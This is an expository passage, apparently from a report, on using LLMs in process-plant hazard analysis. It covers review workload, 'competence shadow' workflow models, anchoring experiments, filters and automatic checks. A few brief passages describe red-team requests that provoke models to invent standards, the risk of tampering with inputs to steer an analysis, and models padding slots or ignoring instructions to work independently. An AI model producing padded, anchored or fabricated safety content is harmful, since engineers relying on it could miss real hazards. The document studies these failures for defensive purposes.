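Software companies have already run into the same problem on a large scale. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines a mid-sized software company whose chief technology officer set a goal in June 2025 of doubling output per engineer with AI, measured by the number of merged pull requests. A pull request is a proposed change to the code, which a colleague normally reviews before the author merges it into the product. The study covers 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026.

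The company reached its goal after ten months. The number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its earlier level, but the number of people reviewing them rose to only 1.5 times, so there were about twice as many pull requests per reviewer. Humans reviewed 68% of pull requests, down from 89%, while an AI tool reviewed about 84%, up from about 19%.

The share of pull requests with a written comment from a human reviewer also fell, from about 39% to about 21%. The typical reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month both before and after the change, but afterwards approved roughly twice as many without comment. We would expect this pattern if reviewers spread a fixed amount of attention over twice the work. It doesn't prove that they had stopped checking, since a reviewer can read a pull request carefully and approve it without comment.

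The company did not get faster at reviewing either. He and colleagues compared changes by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size, and found that AI-written pull requests took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to merging. Overall waiting times fell in 2026, mainly because more changes bypassed substantive human review. Among the changes that did receive it, the slowest tenth still took at least 73 hours from start to finish, compared with about 63 before the surge.

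This was a single company with unlimited AI budgets and a public target, so other companies may see less of this. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) looked at public code from 224 organisations. People reviewed AI-assisted pull requests less often than other pull requests, with a median gap of 8.1 percentage points. The gap disappeared once the researchers weighted the figures by contributor, which suggests that a few very prolific accounts produced most of the gap.

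*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) tracks output through to release, using data on more than 100,000 developers on the code-hosting site GitHub. Developers who had adopted every generation of AI tool, up to autonomous agents, made 180% more commits (saved batches of changes) than comparable developers, but worked on only 50% more projects and published only 30% more releases.

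The researchers explain the drop with a model in which the output of each stage needs human work at the next. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI output and human effort. An elasticity near zero means that more of one hardly makes up for a shortage of the other, so extra code is of little use without more people to review and release it. In such a model, even unlimited free code raises final output by only a finite amount, for the same reason that a free and flawless worksheet still takes 20 hours to read. Their data can't separate the effect of review from that of the other human decisions involved in publishing a release. They also warn that the numbers may not apply to other fields.

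### Why flat revert rates prove little about safety

He and colleagues found that the share of pull requests that were reverts fell slightly over the period, even as human review thinned out. A revert is a change that undoes an earlier one, often because the earlier one broke something. Authors of AI-written changes also weren't unusually busy fixing them afterwards. They were about 5 percentage points more likely to open a bug fix within a week, but the increase was about the same for unrelated new features. A manager at the process plant might conclude that thinner human review does no harm.

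He and colleagues treat the result only as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, and point out that many defects and incidents don't lead to a revert. The company may also have applied its "created by AI" label mostly to safer changes. AI tools were reviewing most of the code, so the result can't show whether people could have handled twice as much review on their own.

The result is even harder to apply to a hazard analysis, because somebody has to notice a fault before reverting it. Faulty code in a busy product may fail in front of customers on its first day. But suppose a missing row in a HAZOP leads to an explosion on average once in 500 years of operation. The chance of that explosion happening in the first ten months is less than 0.2%, so the plant's record would almost certainly be the same as if the worksheet had been good. Developers can also undo a change in minutes, whereas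 the plant may have to shut down to fit the flow sensor that the worksheet should have recommended.

### Measured times in LLM-assisted hazard analysis

Several reports on hazard analysis claim that LLMs save time, but most of their timings are for generation. Liang and Sin's figure of 20 minutes covers only drafting. They present the tool as a way to shift engineers' effort towards review, but don't report how long that review takes. Raeisdanaei and colleagues say their tool saves engineers time and effort, but they measured the accuracy of its output, not the time engineers spent.

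Nouri and colleagues, who worked with Volvo Cars, are more careful. In less than a day, their tool produced a complete HARA for a function that steers a car around an obstacle, which usually takes a team of experts much longer. They say that this time excludes expert review, "which necessarily take[s] time". The output was too long to review in full, so the model chose a sample of 20 hazardous events. *Welcome Your New AI Teammate* (2024), a companion paper, says the model picked five from each of four groups based on malfunction type and severity. One reviewer's comment refers to event number 196, so the full table was probably about ten times as long as the sample.

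Nine experts from three companies made 71 comments on those 20 events. Some comments repeated each other or fell outside the study's scope, and others applied to several rows. Someone would still have to discuss and settle dozens of comments for a tenth of the table, and the "less than a day" does not include that work. The researchers later considered having the model filter out irrelevant safety goals, but decided against it because it might remove relevant ones. They left the filtering to engineers, while admitting that it is time-consuming.

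Fraunhofer IKS reports that its HARA tool takes less expert effort than traditional workshops. But on a small manufacturing example, the tool's results were less complete than those of experts working alone. Some of the saving may therefore come from missed hazards, which nobody spent time on.

In *Beyond Words*, Esposito, Palagiano and colleagues (2024) timed reviewers of IT security risk analyses at an Italian company. Two human analysts took 148 and 211 minutes to write an analysis, while versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 took between 1 and 21 minutes. Three reviewers, who checked both the human and model analyses, took 33, 33 and 50 minutes. On average, reviewing an analysis took about a fifth as long as a human took to write one, which would leave about 140 minutes for corrections before the saving was gone.

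This comparison is less favourable than it looks for two reasons. First, the reviewers rated the analyses but did not repair them, and the unmodified models' analyses would have needed a lot of repair. Only about half of the risks they reported were real, compared with 89% for the human analysts. Second, the reviewers had 15, 35 and 45 years of experience, while the analysts had 3 and 5. Part of the difference in speed may come from seniority, and a security director's time is scarcer than a junior administrator's.

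The estimate of manual effort is often the weakest part of the comparison. *A Retrieval Augmented Generation System for Automated Functional Safety Analysis* cites "industry experience" for its estimate that an FMEA for one pair of car software modules takes 4 to 8 hours by hand. Outside safety work, *AI-Assisted Computational Reproducibility on the FABRIC Testbed* (2026) reports a four- to sixfold reduction in effort from using AI agents to repeat published computing experiments. The researchers counted the hours they spent reviewing code, fixing errors and prompting again, but they based the manual hours on their recollections of similar work, so they warn that the reduction is not a measured speedup.

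Human hours are easy to overlook when spread over a long project. *Learning from Past Mistakes* (2026), an industrial study that used LLMs to analyse software defects, puts the time spent prompting, reviewing, correcting and validating at 100 to 150 person-hours over about a year and a half. The author did most of this work, with help from senior technical managers. The only AI spending was on ordinary subscriptions, so a budget that listed only purchases would have left out the staff time, which was nearly the whole cost.

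### Timing the pilot

The team at the plant can get better figures than these from its own pilot with almost no extra work. Two engineers are already analysing a couple of sections by hand, so they only need to note their hours and the number of rows they produce. The two experts who judge the shuffled rows can time their reading. They should then time themselves repairing a dozen or so of the faulty rows, because repair times vary a lot. Deleting a duplicate takes seconds, while working out what really happens when the circulation pump stops may take an hour.

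The experts should work without a time limit. If they know management wants 2 minutes a row, they will probably take that long, and the pilot's result will match the schedule even if the schedule is unrealistic. The team should also record all time in person-hours and time the search for missing items separately.

The pilot will often fail to show which route is faster. Suppose 20 of the 50 sampled rows need repair. The estimated repair rate is 40%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 28% to 54%. For the 200-row draft, with the other illustrative figures unchanged, the generated route would take between 33 and 42 hours, compared with 40 by hand, not counting any search for missing items. A pilot of this size is enough to rule out a draft that would take twice as long as manual work or to confirm a very large saving, but not to resolve a difference of a few hours. When the difference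 is that small, the team would do better to choose the route on which it expects to find more of the hazards.

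## Deciding whether people or the model analyse first

The six engineers at the process plant could correct the model's worksheet, analyse the unit themselves before looking at the model's version, or have the model only format and cross-reference what they have written. The order matters if reading a draft makes it harder to think of what the draft lacks. Siddique argues in *The Competence Shadow* that it does, and expresses the argument in formulas, which at least make its assumptions explicit.

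### How a draft could narrow the search

Siddique uses "competence shadow" to mean the way seeing an AI-generated analysis narrows an analyst's reasoning. Four mechanisms produce it in serial review. Siddique gives each one a factor between 0 and 1, which represents the share of the analyst's searching ability that remains.

The draft influences which failures reviewers consider. If all 200 rows concern normal operation, an engineer may come to see shutdown as a separate subject and never consider the air entering the cooling column. Siddique assumes that reviewers could still find 80% of the possible failures, which gives a factor of 0.8. Checking the draft also leaves less attention for finding what it missed. The assumption here is that reviewers spend 70% of their effort verifying rows and only 30% searching, which gives a factor of 0.3.

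An engineer who does think of the air may still doubt herself. When she sees that a long, competent-looking worksheet doesn't mention it, she may decide that she misunderstood the vent and say nothing. Siddique assumes that engineers keep 70% of the findings that are missing from the draft.

The last mechanism is schedule cuts, which Siddique expects managers to make. Cutting a 40-hour analysis to 24 hours gives a factor of 0.6. Siddique calls this a ratchet because the finished worksheet looks much the same either way, so nothing discourages managers from cutting the next schedule further.

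The product of the four factors, *v*, is about 0.10, so a reviewer keeps a tenth of the ability to find what the draft lacks. Siddique also assumes that an engineer working alone finds a share *h* = 85% of the issues, and that the model finds *m* = 65%. Serial review by one person then finds

*m* + (1 − *m*)*vh* = 0.65 + 0.35 × 0.10 × 0.85 ≈ 68%

The model contributes 65 points of this and the reviewer adds 3. The engineer would have done 17 points better without AI. Without the four mechanisms, the same review would find about 95%.

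In Siddique's breakdown, attention accounts for most of the loss, at 17 points, compared with 6 for framing and 2 each for self-doubt and the schedule. But these sizes depend on the order in which the factors are subtracted, because the factors multiply. The schedule would account for 12 points if it were subtracted first, so the breakdown doesn't show that deadlines are harmless.

Siddique chose all these values as plausible illustrations and says that nobody has measured them in safety engineering. Siddique also claims that the paper's qualitative conclusions hold for a wide range of values, but they hold only if the shadow is fairly strong. A reviewer who kept about two thirds of their searching ability would match the 85% that the engineer finds alone. For example, if each of the four factors were 0.9, the reviewer would keep 66% and serial review would find 84.5%.

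### Siddique's four workflows

Siddique regards serial review as the field's unexamined default and compares it with three alternatives.

In independent analysis, people and the model analyse the system without seeing each other's work, and someone then merges the results. No draft exists to frame anyone's thinking. The formula for *k* analysts is

1 − *cb* − (1 − *c*)(1 − *h*)ᵏ(1 − *m*)

Here *c* = 0.3 is how much people and the model tend to miss the same things, and *b* = 0.4 is the probability of a shared blind spot. With three analysts, the result is 88%.

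Another option is to confine the model to auxiliary tasks, such as putting finished rows into the template or looking up clauses of a standard. People do all the analysis, so the result is *h*(1 − *ed*), where *e* is the rate of errors at the boundary between the two kinds of task and *d* is the share of issues that such errors can affect. Siddique sets *e* at 3% and *d* at 50%, which gives 84%, with a 30% time saving on the auxiliary work. The boundary is easy to get wrong. For example, a model asked only to tidy the wording might change "air enters through the condenser vent" to "condenser vent fault", which omits the hazard.

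In the fourth workflow, people complete their own analysis first and the model then challenges it by proposing what they missed. The formula is

*h* + (1 − *h*)*am*(1 − *r*)

People accept 70% of the model's valid suggestions (*a* = 0.7). The factor *r* = 0.3 allows for anchoring in the other direction, since a model that has read the team's worksheet may follow the team's view of the system. With these values, human-first analysis finds 90%, the highest of the four results.

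### Errors and unequal comparisons

The figures so far come from the first version of the paper, and several of them don't survive a check.

Siddique says serial review does no harm once the model finds at least 74% of the issues, but the paper's own formula for that threshold, *h*(1 − *v*)/(1 − *vh*), gives 84% with the values above. The correct figure also makes more sense, because a reviewer who adds almost nothing can't make up for a weak model, so the model has to be nearly as good as the engineer it replaces.

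The 88% for independent analysis is for three analysts and a model, while the baseline is one analyst. With one analyst and a model, the formula gives 84%, slightly below the baseline. Three analysts reach 87.9% with the model and 87.8% without it, so nearly all of the improvement comes from the extra people.

The 84% figure also can't be right, because adding the model's findings to a list that already contains 85% of the issues can't lower that share. The formula counts shared blind spots as extra misses, although the engineer's 85% already accounts for them. With no AI at all, it would give a lone analyst only 78%. It is safer to calculate the range directly. The merged list contains 85% of the issues if the model finds nothing new, and about 95% if its misses are unrelated to the engineer's. The real figure is probably between the two, but estimating it requires knowing how much the two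 sets of misses overlap.

Schedule pressure also makes the comparison unfair. Siddique writes that it weakens independent and human-first analysis too, with a milder factor of about 0.85, but leaves that factor out of both results. With it included, human-first analysis drops from 90% to 81%. Human-first analysis loses its advantage over an unhurried engineer once schedule pressure makes the engineer doing it miss more than about 8% of what they would otherwise have found.

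The following table puts all the workflows on the same footing, with one analyst each and Siddique's other values unchanged.

| Workflow | As published | One analyst, no schedule pressure | One analyst, schedule factor 0.85 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serial review | 68% | 70% | 69% |
| Independent analysis | 88% | 84% | 81% |
| AI for auxiliary tasks only | 84% | 84% | 71% |
| Human first, AI as challenger | 90% | 90% | 81% |
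| No AI | 85% | 85% | 72% |

Under equal schedule pressure, serial review still comes last, but only 3 points behind an engineer with no AI. The 17-point gap in the paper arises partly because serial review gets 24 hours and the engineer gets 40. That unequal comparison is realistic if managers shorten the schedule only when a model writes the draft.

### What the formulas leave out

Every result above is the share of real issues found, so false entries don't lower it. A model that listed 90% of the hazards in a worksheet of 2,000 mostly invalid rows would score 90%, although no team could review that worksheet properly. Ignoring false entries is a serious omission because most of the scenarios in the worksheets that Lee and colleagues tested were invalid.

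Siddique also assumes perfect verification, in which reviewers keep every true finding from the draft. An engineer in a hurry may well strike out a true row that looks strange. Mbaka and Tuma (2024), in *Usefulness of data flow diagrams and large language models*, designed an experiment that would count such mistakes in computer security. Participants judge a list of threats, half of them real and half bogus, with or without LLM advice and with or without a diagram of the system. One bogus threat is that an outsider could submit code to a GitHub repository, but the owner can guard against this by protecting the branches. The researchers expected that people who trust the model's first advice would accept more of the bogus threats. They piloted the design with 41 master's students before a planned study with practitioners. The design can measure both wrongly accepted and wrongly rejected threats,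 but it can't show whether people search better before seeing a list, because everyone starts with one.

The formulas also treat ability as proportional to time, so an engineer with 18% of the time finds 18% as much. In practice, an engineer probably finds more in the first hours of a search than in the last. In a simple model where hazards turn up at a steadily declining rate, serial review finds 71% instead of 68%, and the ranking stays the same.

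A better model would change the ranking. If the LLM found 90% of the issues, serial review would find 91% even with the strong shadow, more than the engineer's 85%. Human-first analysis would find 92% without schedule pressure but only 84% with the factor of 0.85. Siddique's argument therefore applies to models that are clearly worse than the experts, and a team with a better model could reasonably let it analyse first.

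Shared blind spots would weaken that case in two ways. First, if the 10% of hazards that the model misses are the same ones that engineers tend to miss, the reviewer adds nothing and the result stays at 90%. Second, the 90% is usually measured against a list that experts wrote, which leaves out hazards that neither experts nor models think of. If those make up 12% of all real hazards, the model finds 79% of the total, serial review 80% and the engineer 75%. Serial review still finds the most, but one hazard in five is missing from a worksheet that everyone believes is 90% complete.

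Finally, the formulas count all issues equally, but a team that finds 80% of the issues, including one that could cause an explosion, has done better than a team that finds 90% but misses that one. No published result shows which order is better for finding rare, severe issues.

### Evidence on framing, attention and time

In *Fault Trees*, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) showed people differently structured fault trees for the event "a car fails to start" and asked how likely the various causes were. People were quite insensitive to what the researchers had left out of a tree. They also gave a branch more importance when it appeared as two separate branches. This second effect could matter as well, because generated worksheets often contain near-duplicates. For example, four rows about the pump might make the pump look like the plant's main problem.

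When a fault tree has missing branches but includes one labelled "all other causes", people should move the probability of the missing causes there, but they move only part of it. Russo and Kolzow (1994) tested several explanations in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees* and identified availability, the tendency to judge how likely a cause is by how easily it comes to mind, as a broad threat to such estimates. Siddique describes something similar. But the participants were estimating probabilities, and they had less help in thinking of absent causes than an engineer with a drawing and a list of guide words.

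A much newer experiment had more mixed results. In *ChatGPT, what am I missing?* (Ma, Jazmati and colleagues, 2026), 800 people prepared for a humanitarian negotiation from 15 case documents. One group had no AI, another had a chatbot, and a third received a completed AI analysis in a framework that professional negotiators use. The fourth group started with the same framework empty and decided, step by step, what the AI should fill in.

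Together, the groups with AI covered more of the important points than the people without it, and the two groups with the framework did better than the chatbot group. The researchers detected no difference in coverage between the completed analysis and the step-by-step version. Siddique's theory implies that people who started from the completed analysis should have missed more. However, the participants came from an online panel and were not professional negotiators, so their unaided work was probably much weaker than the AI's, and weak analysts gain from almost any competent draft.

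The improvement was also limited to what the framework covered. Participants covered several aspects of the facts and the possible deals better, but not the risks of those deals. Few of them asked the AI to verify or challenge its analysis. Ma and colleagues link this kind of result to the "unprompted-item blind spot" in research on decision aids, where people overlook items that the aid doesn't mention. However, participants found the step-by-step version less effortful than working with the completed analysis.

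The assumption that reviewers give 70% of their effort to verification has even less evidence behind it. A climate assessment that started from AI drafts suggests that experts can do a lot more than verify. *AI-Assisted Scientific Assessment* (2026) compared the drafts with the final report sentence by sentence. Most of the AI's sentences had a counterpart in the report, but the report was longer and most of its sentences had no counterpart in the drafts. The comparison doesn't show whether the experts added what the drafts had overlooked or only expanded on their topics, and the study had no comparison group of experts who started from a blank page.

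The experiments use too short a timescale to show the effects of schedule pressure. *Deciding Fast and Slow* (2020) tested whether more time helps people move away from an AI's answer. Participants saw an AI prediction and had 10, 15, 20 or 25 seconds to answer. Some of the predictions were wrong, and participants knew enough to correct them. Nobody can use an effect measured over seconds to estimate what happens when a manager cuts review time from 40 hours to 24.

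### Experiments that vary the order

Siddique calls for controlled studies in which safety engineers carry out hazard analyses under each of the four workflows. Until someone runs them, the closest evidence comes from medicine and laboratory tasks.

In *Bias by Necessity* (2026), people estimating quantities were less anchored by a high or low number if they read background information before seeing it rather than after. Their estimates moved on average about half of the way from the number to the true value when they saw the number first, and about two thirds of the way when they read first. (The paper reports a standardised effect of 0.52, but its means and standard deviations imply nearly 0.8.) Reading the drawings before the draft should help for the same reason, if a list of hazards affects people in the same way as a single number.

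In the most relevant trial, reported in *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025), 70 American doctors diagnosed up to six written cases based on real patients. For each case, they named three possible diagnoses with evidence for and against, chose a final diagnosis and proposed next steps. One group saw the answer of a customised GPT-4 before giving their own. The other group answered first, using ordinary references, and then pasted the case and their answers into the system, which was supposed to do its own analysis and compare it with theirs. Graders marked the answers on a 19-point scale without knowing which group had written them.

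| Condition | Average score |
|---|---|
| Doctors without AI | 75% |
| Own answer first, AI second | 82% |
| AI first | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% |

The difference between the two orders could easily be chance, with a 95% confidence interval from 2 points in favour of doctors answering first to 8 points in favour of them seeing the AI first. On the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most to the patient, doctors who saw the AI first scored about 9 points higher. The 75% comes from the answers that the other doctors gave before seeing the AI, so their 7-point improvement compares the same people before and after. Their scores on the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12.

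Siddique's ranking assumes that the person is better than the model, but in this trial the AI was better than the doctors, which may explain why the trial produced a different order. With 75% for the person and 87% for the model, Siddique's formulas give 88% for serial review and 86% for human first, the same order as in the trial. This agreement is only suggestive, because the trial scored diagnoses rather than measuring the share of hazards found. A written case also contains the facts the doctor needs, so nobody had to work out that something absent from the page could happen, as was necessary with the kerosene column.

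Having doctors answer before the AI took little extra time. Cases took an average of 688 seconds when doctors answered first and 631 seconds when the AI did. When Everett and colleagues left out six doctors who hadn't followed the instructions, the doctors-first average rose to 723 seconds, about 15% more than with the AI first.

The trial also produced direct evidence of the reverse anchoring that Siddique only assumed. The system was explicitly told to analyse the case before considering the doctor's answers, but its "independent" list contained all three of the doctor's diagnoses in 48% of the sampled cases, compared with 3% when it hadn't seen them. The doctors who worked first therefore got a less independent second opinion than the designers intended, which may be one reason that order didn't do better. Telling the model to ignore the team's worksheet is evidently not enough, so the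 team needs to keep the worksheet out of the prompt.

If hiding the worksheet from the model removes reverse anchoring completely, Siddique's human-first result rises from 90% to 92%. This workflow combines two of the original four, because people finish their analysis first and the model works from the drawings alone.

Having people analyse first may keep them from anchoring on the model's answer, but once they have committed to their own answer, they may resist good advice. In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato (2022) compared showing radiologists AI findings at the start of a case with showing them after a provisional decision. Everett and colleagues cite the study as having found that AI findings shown first anchor the reader. *From Evidence to Decision* (2024), which summarises several such experiments, reports that deciding first helped people avoid relying on wrong recommendations, but that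 experts who decided first used the AI less even when it was more accurate. In one of the experiments, the order made no significant difference to accuracy, although people who decided first were 65% more likely to revise their answers.

*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) reanalyses an experiment on predicting re-arrest and also finds that deciding first can bring people's reliance on the AI closer to the right level without necessarily helping them tell when the AI is right and when they are. This may be less of a problem in hazard analysis than in diagnosis, because a doctor who accepts the AI's final diagnosis has to give up her own, whereas engineers can add the model's hazard to the worksheet without deleting any of theirs. They still have to judge whether that hazard is real, and pride may make them judge it too harshly.

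### A rule for choosing

The evidence supports having people analyse first where a missing item could be catastrophic and the model hasn't been shown to be reliable, but it doesn't justify a ban on serial review. Having people go first takes longer than writing the worksheet by hand, so the team needs to decide where the extra hours are justified.

The illustrative time estimates below use the earlier figures for a 200-row worksheet and a team of six: 12 minutes to write a row, 6 to check one, 10 to repair or write up one, and 4 hours of set-up by one engineer. The estimate for serial review assumes that 40% of the draft's rows are faulty. The estimate for auxiliary tasks assumes that a quarter of the manual hours go to formatting and similar work, and that the team saves 30% of that time, which is Siddique's figure. In the people-first workflow, one engineer sorts the model's 200 rows at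 a minute each, and the team discusses the 50 that seem new and keeps 10.

| Workflow | Person-hours |
|---|---|
| Serial review | 204 |
| AI for auxiliary tasks only | 226 |
| Written by hand, no AI | 240 |
| People first, then a model that has not seen their work | 287 |

Set-up may take longer than estimated. The CfAA, a research centre at the University of York, warns that putting the necessary safeguards around generative AI can be closer in effort to "building a custom software system" than to using purchased software. A plant that analyses one new unit every few years would spread that effort over few worksheets.

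The model can handle formatting, numbering and cross-references in any part of the plant, as long as an engineer compares the rows before and after. For work that requires judging what could happen, who analyses first depends on severity. The team can judge severity by the worst credible accident in each section of the plant. It can't rely on the severity of individual rows, because the row that matters may be missing. The furnace, the hot oil circuit and the kerosene column can burn or explode, so the team does its own analysis of them and saves the result before opening the model's version. If the worst accident in a section would only spoil a batch or stop production for a day, serial review is a reasonable way to save time.

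Strong results could justify serial review in more dangerous sections, but a small pilot has too few hazards to provide them. Suppose the engineers found 20 hazards in the pilot sections and the draft contained 18 of them. The estimate is 90%, above the 84% threshold, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 70% to 97%. To put the lower end above 84%, the engineers would have to find around 150 hazards by hand, with 90% of them in the draft. A company could collect that many over several projects if it didn't change the model or the prompt in the meantime. Even then, the threshold depends on Siddique's guess that an engineer finds 85% of hazards.

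If half of the 200 rows belong to dangerous sections, analysing those sections people-first and using serial review for the rest takes about 246 person-hours, almost as long as writing the whole worksheet by hand. Compared with writing it by hand, the team searches the furnace and the column twice but searches everything else less thoroughly. A team that doesn't have time for the second search should still analyse the dangerous sections by hand and leave the model's draft of them unopened, which reduces the total to about 224 person-hours.

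## Cutting the material before people read it

Someone has to read the model's rows whether the team checks them or compares them with its own. In the earlier time estimates, shortening the draft saved more hours than making it more accurate. Software can shorten or sort the draft before people read it, but it mostly removes faults that reviewers would have noticed anyway, and it sometimes deletes a real hazard from the draft.

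### How a filter can mislead

Suppose 120 of 300 rows are faulty, and a filter deletes 90 of the faulty rows and 10 sound ones. Of the 200 rows left, 30 (15%) are faulty. Reviewers have a third fewer rows to read, and the total time under the earlier break-even formula drops from 54 hours to 29, compared with 40 hours for writing by hand.

The filter passed the 30 faulty rows because they resemble correct ones, and people will probably find them hard to spot too. Suppose reviewers notice 90% of the faults that the filter can catch, but only 40% of the others. The last column of the table lowers that 40% to 20%, because people tend to miss more faults when faults are rare.

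| | No filter | Filter | Filter, less alert reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rows to read | 300 | 200 | 200 |
| Faulty rows among them | 120 | 30 | 30 |
| Faults that reviewers find | 93 | 12 | 6 |
| Faults left after review | 27 | 18 | 24 |
| Sound rows lost | 0 | 10 | 10 |

The filter still helps here, but much less than the fall from 120 faults to 30 suggests. A manager who sees a cleaner draft and shortens the review could easily lose the whole benefit.

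The 10 sound rows that the filter deleted may matter more than all of this. If one of them describes air entering the kerosene column, the filter has turned a correct row into a missing item. The team should keep the deleted rows in a separate list and have an engineer skim all of them, because a spot check of 20 would miss any particular row four times out of five. At a minute each, the 100 rows would take less than two of the 25 hours that the filter saved.

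### Limiting the scope before generation

The team can also restrict the model to certain equipment, operating modes or kinds of accident. This prevents irrelevant rows, such as the satellite scenario in the wheel brake analysis, but it also excludes every hazard outside the limits. For example, a draft restricted to normal operation can't include the hazard of air entering after shutdown. However, engineers can write the restriction at the top of the worksheet, where an assessor can question it.

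People should set the limits of the analysis themselves. Fraunhofer IESE, a German research institute, built this into LASAR, a tool for hazard analysis and risk assessment (HARA). Engineers pick the situations from a catalogue, so the model can't exclude a relevant one.

In Fraunhofer IKS's Hazard Identification Tool, an engineer writes a short description of the system, which the tool expands into a fuller description and a list of requirements. The engineer corrects both before the model proposes any hazards. The model then writes short entries in a fixed format, using relevant passages from safety documents. To find these passages, the model first drafts a hypothetical answer, and the software searches the documents for similar text.

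The institute's HARA Assistant, AS-PHALT, has similar checkpoints. After the model proposes hazards, engineers remove duplicates, flag irrelevant entries and refine the list. According to Fraunhofer IKS, the tool suggests ratings for severity, exposure, probability and avoidability only after this review, then calculates a safety integrity level from those ratings.

Correcting one sentence in the system description can prevent a dozen bad rows, but the list can also miss a dozen hazards if the description leaves something out. Fraunhofer IKS tested its approach on collaborative manufacturing. Its *Safety engineering support through generative AI and large language models* describes such a setting, in which a robot arm works beside a person, a mobile robot brings components and a camera secures the work area. If the description didn't mention that the mobile robot can park in front of the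 camera, every hazard on the list could be correct, but the list could still lack the one in which the arm keeps moving because the camera can't see the person.

In the test, the structured workflow produced better hazards than an off-the-shelf LLM, though its list was less complete than the experts' own. One small case can't show how much of the improvement came from the checkpoints and how much from the retrieved documents.

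### Fixed slots and automatic checks

Constitutional Meta-STPA, the tool presented in *Who Analyses the Analyser?*, leaves less of the structure to the model. Its software creates four slots for unsafe control actions per control action, and the model has to fill each slot or mark it "not applicable". For each unsafe control action, the software also adds a slot for a constraint that would prevent it.

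The number of slots still depends on the model, because the model lists the control actions. In tests of the tool on an automatic brake, an infusion pump and a drone's landing controller, GPT-4o produced an average of 45 unsafe control actions per system and Claude Sonnet 4 produced 183. At four slots per control action, GPT-4o must have listed about 11 control actions per system and Claude about 46. Both analyses are complete by the tool's standard. GPT-4o's takes about a quarter of the time to read, but nobody has checked whether the 138 extra items in Claude's are real hazards or padding.

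Giving models slots may also encourage them to fill every one. When Claude Opus 4.8 used the tool to analyse the tool itself, it filled all 156 slots and marked none "not applicable". Reviewers also shouldn't skip slots that are marked "not applicable". DeepSeek-V3 returned eight unusable answers, some cut off in the middle, and the software recorded those slots as "not applicable". The log records these failures, but someone who reads only the worksheet could mistake them for the model's judgements.

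Eight automatic checks then look for problems such as empty slots, missing evidence, standards that aren't on a reference list, vague words like "adequate", and claims like "certification-ready". If they find an error, the tool won't produce a PDF or email the analysis unless an engineer gives a written reason. It always saves the working files, so engineers can read and repair a failed analysis.

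These checks remove malformed rows and some generic ones with almost no effort, but they don't test whether the content is correct. "The controller shall shut off the furnace within 60 seconds of losing flow" includes a controller and a measurable limit, so it passes even if the oil overheats after 20 seconds. In the self-analysis, all 156 unsafe control actions had links to a hazard and a constraint, but the software guarantees only that these links exist and doesn't check whether they make sense.

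One of the link checks looks for hazards that no unsafe control action could cause. Such a hazard may mean that the control structure is missing a controller. The self-analysis had no such hazards.

### Hazards in the tool itself

In this self-analysis, the researchers treated the model, the checks, the comparison between models, the export gate and the engineer on call as controllers, and asked how each could act unsafely. They found several possible problems that a reviewer can't see in the worksheet. The tool might fail to log a call to the model, mix results from different model versions, change its instructions between runs or email a report with unresolved errors. Someone could also tamper with the system description to steer the analysis.

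They turned these findings into eight rules for the software, such as recording the exact model version. Another 21 rules cover how the model should write an analysis. Together, the 29 rules make up the "constitution" in the tool's name.

The main test used 20 requests designed to provoke bad behaviour, such as inventing a standard or leaving out one of the four types of unsafe action. The 21 writing rules raised the average score from 1.03 to 1.85 out of 2 and the share of fully safe answers from 10% to 80%. A general list of principles that Anthropic published for Claude made almost no difference.

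The researchers also used a keyword search to count how many of the 29 rules reappeared when the tool analysed itself. Claude Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 4 together recovered 26, and a weaker pair of GPT models recovered 15. The count measures quality poorly, because the weaker pair recovered more of the eight software rules when it was given no rules. No practising safety engineers have scored the tool's analyses, so the tests show that it produces better-behaved text but not whether it finds the right hazards.

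### Merging duplicates

Constitutional Meta-STPA can run several models on the same system and compare their analyses. An early version compared identifiers and reported 100% disagreement, because the models had given the same controllers different names. The current version compares the words in each pair of items, ignoring common ones such as "the". It divides the number of words the two items share by the number of distinct words across the two, and counts them as a match if the result is above 0.4. A second method, which compares meaning, gave match rates 43 to 61 percentage points higher, so comparing words evidently misses many paraphrases.

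A team that merged duplicates by counting shared words would miss some duplicates and merge some rows that should stay separate. "Pump stops" and "loss of hot oil circulation" have no words in common, so both rows would stay in the worksheet. "Air enters column through condenser vent" and "air enters column through drain valve" share three of seven distinct words, not counting "through", and score 0.43. The software would merge them, although each opening needs its own safeguard. It is safer to have software put suspected duplicates next to each other and let an engineer decide, which takes seconds per pair.

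### Linking each row to its source

A reviewer may spend much of the six minutes per row looking for the right document. *From Safety Documentation to Safety Knowledge Support* (Gangopadhyay, Adler and colleagues, 2026) proposes storing every generated item with its source documents and their versions, its assumptions and any warning signs, such as weak evidence or a possible duplicate. The reviewer's decision and reasons would go into the same record.

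In an example from Gangopadhyay and colleagues, a software change to an infusion pump might delay the alarm for a blocked line. The entry cites the timing requirement, an earlier FMEA row, a test and a complaint, all of which a reviewer can open directly. It also notes the assumption that staff rely on the alarm. The idea is plausible but untested. The researchers plan to measure expert time and the share of unsupported claims, among other things.

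Links make it easier to catch a false or unsupported row if somebody opens the linked document. A citation can point to a real page that doesn't support the claim and still make the row look more trustworthy.

Deleting every row without a source would be a serious mistake, because it would favour hazards that somebody has already written down. It would remove the row about air entering the column, because no document at the plant mentions that hazard. Gangopadhyay and colleagues avoid this problem by treating weak support as a reason to look more carefully.

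### A second model as reviewer

Yu and colleagues tested whether LLMs can review safety and security cases. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash reviewed four published cases from the car industry, medicine and computing. The models judged whether a reader could follow the argument, whether its structure was correct, whether it was complete and unambiguous, and whether it withstood criticism. They ran five times with each of three kinds of prompt, producing 960 reviews in total. Two researchers agreed on rating guidelines, and one of them then rated every review from 1 (best) to 5.

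Step-by-step instructions helped a lot. Without them, average usefulness scores ranged from 3.15 to 4.65, where lower is better. With them and a worked example, DeepSeek-R1, the best model overall, scored 1.9 on structure and between 2.8 and 3 on the other criteria, which is only moderately useful.

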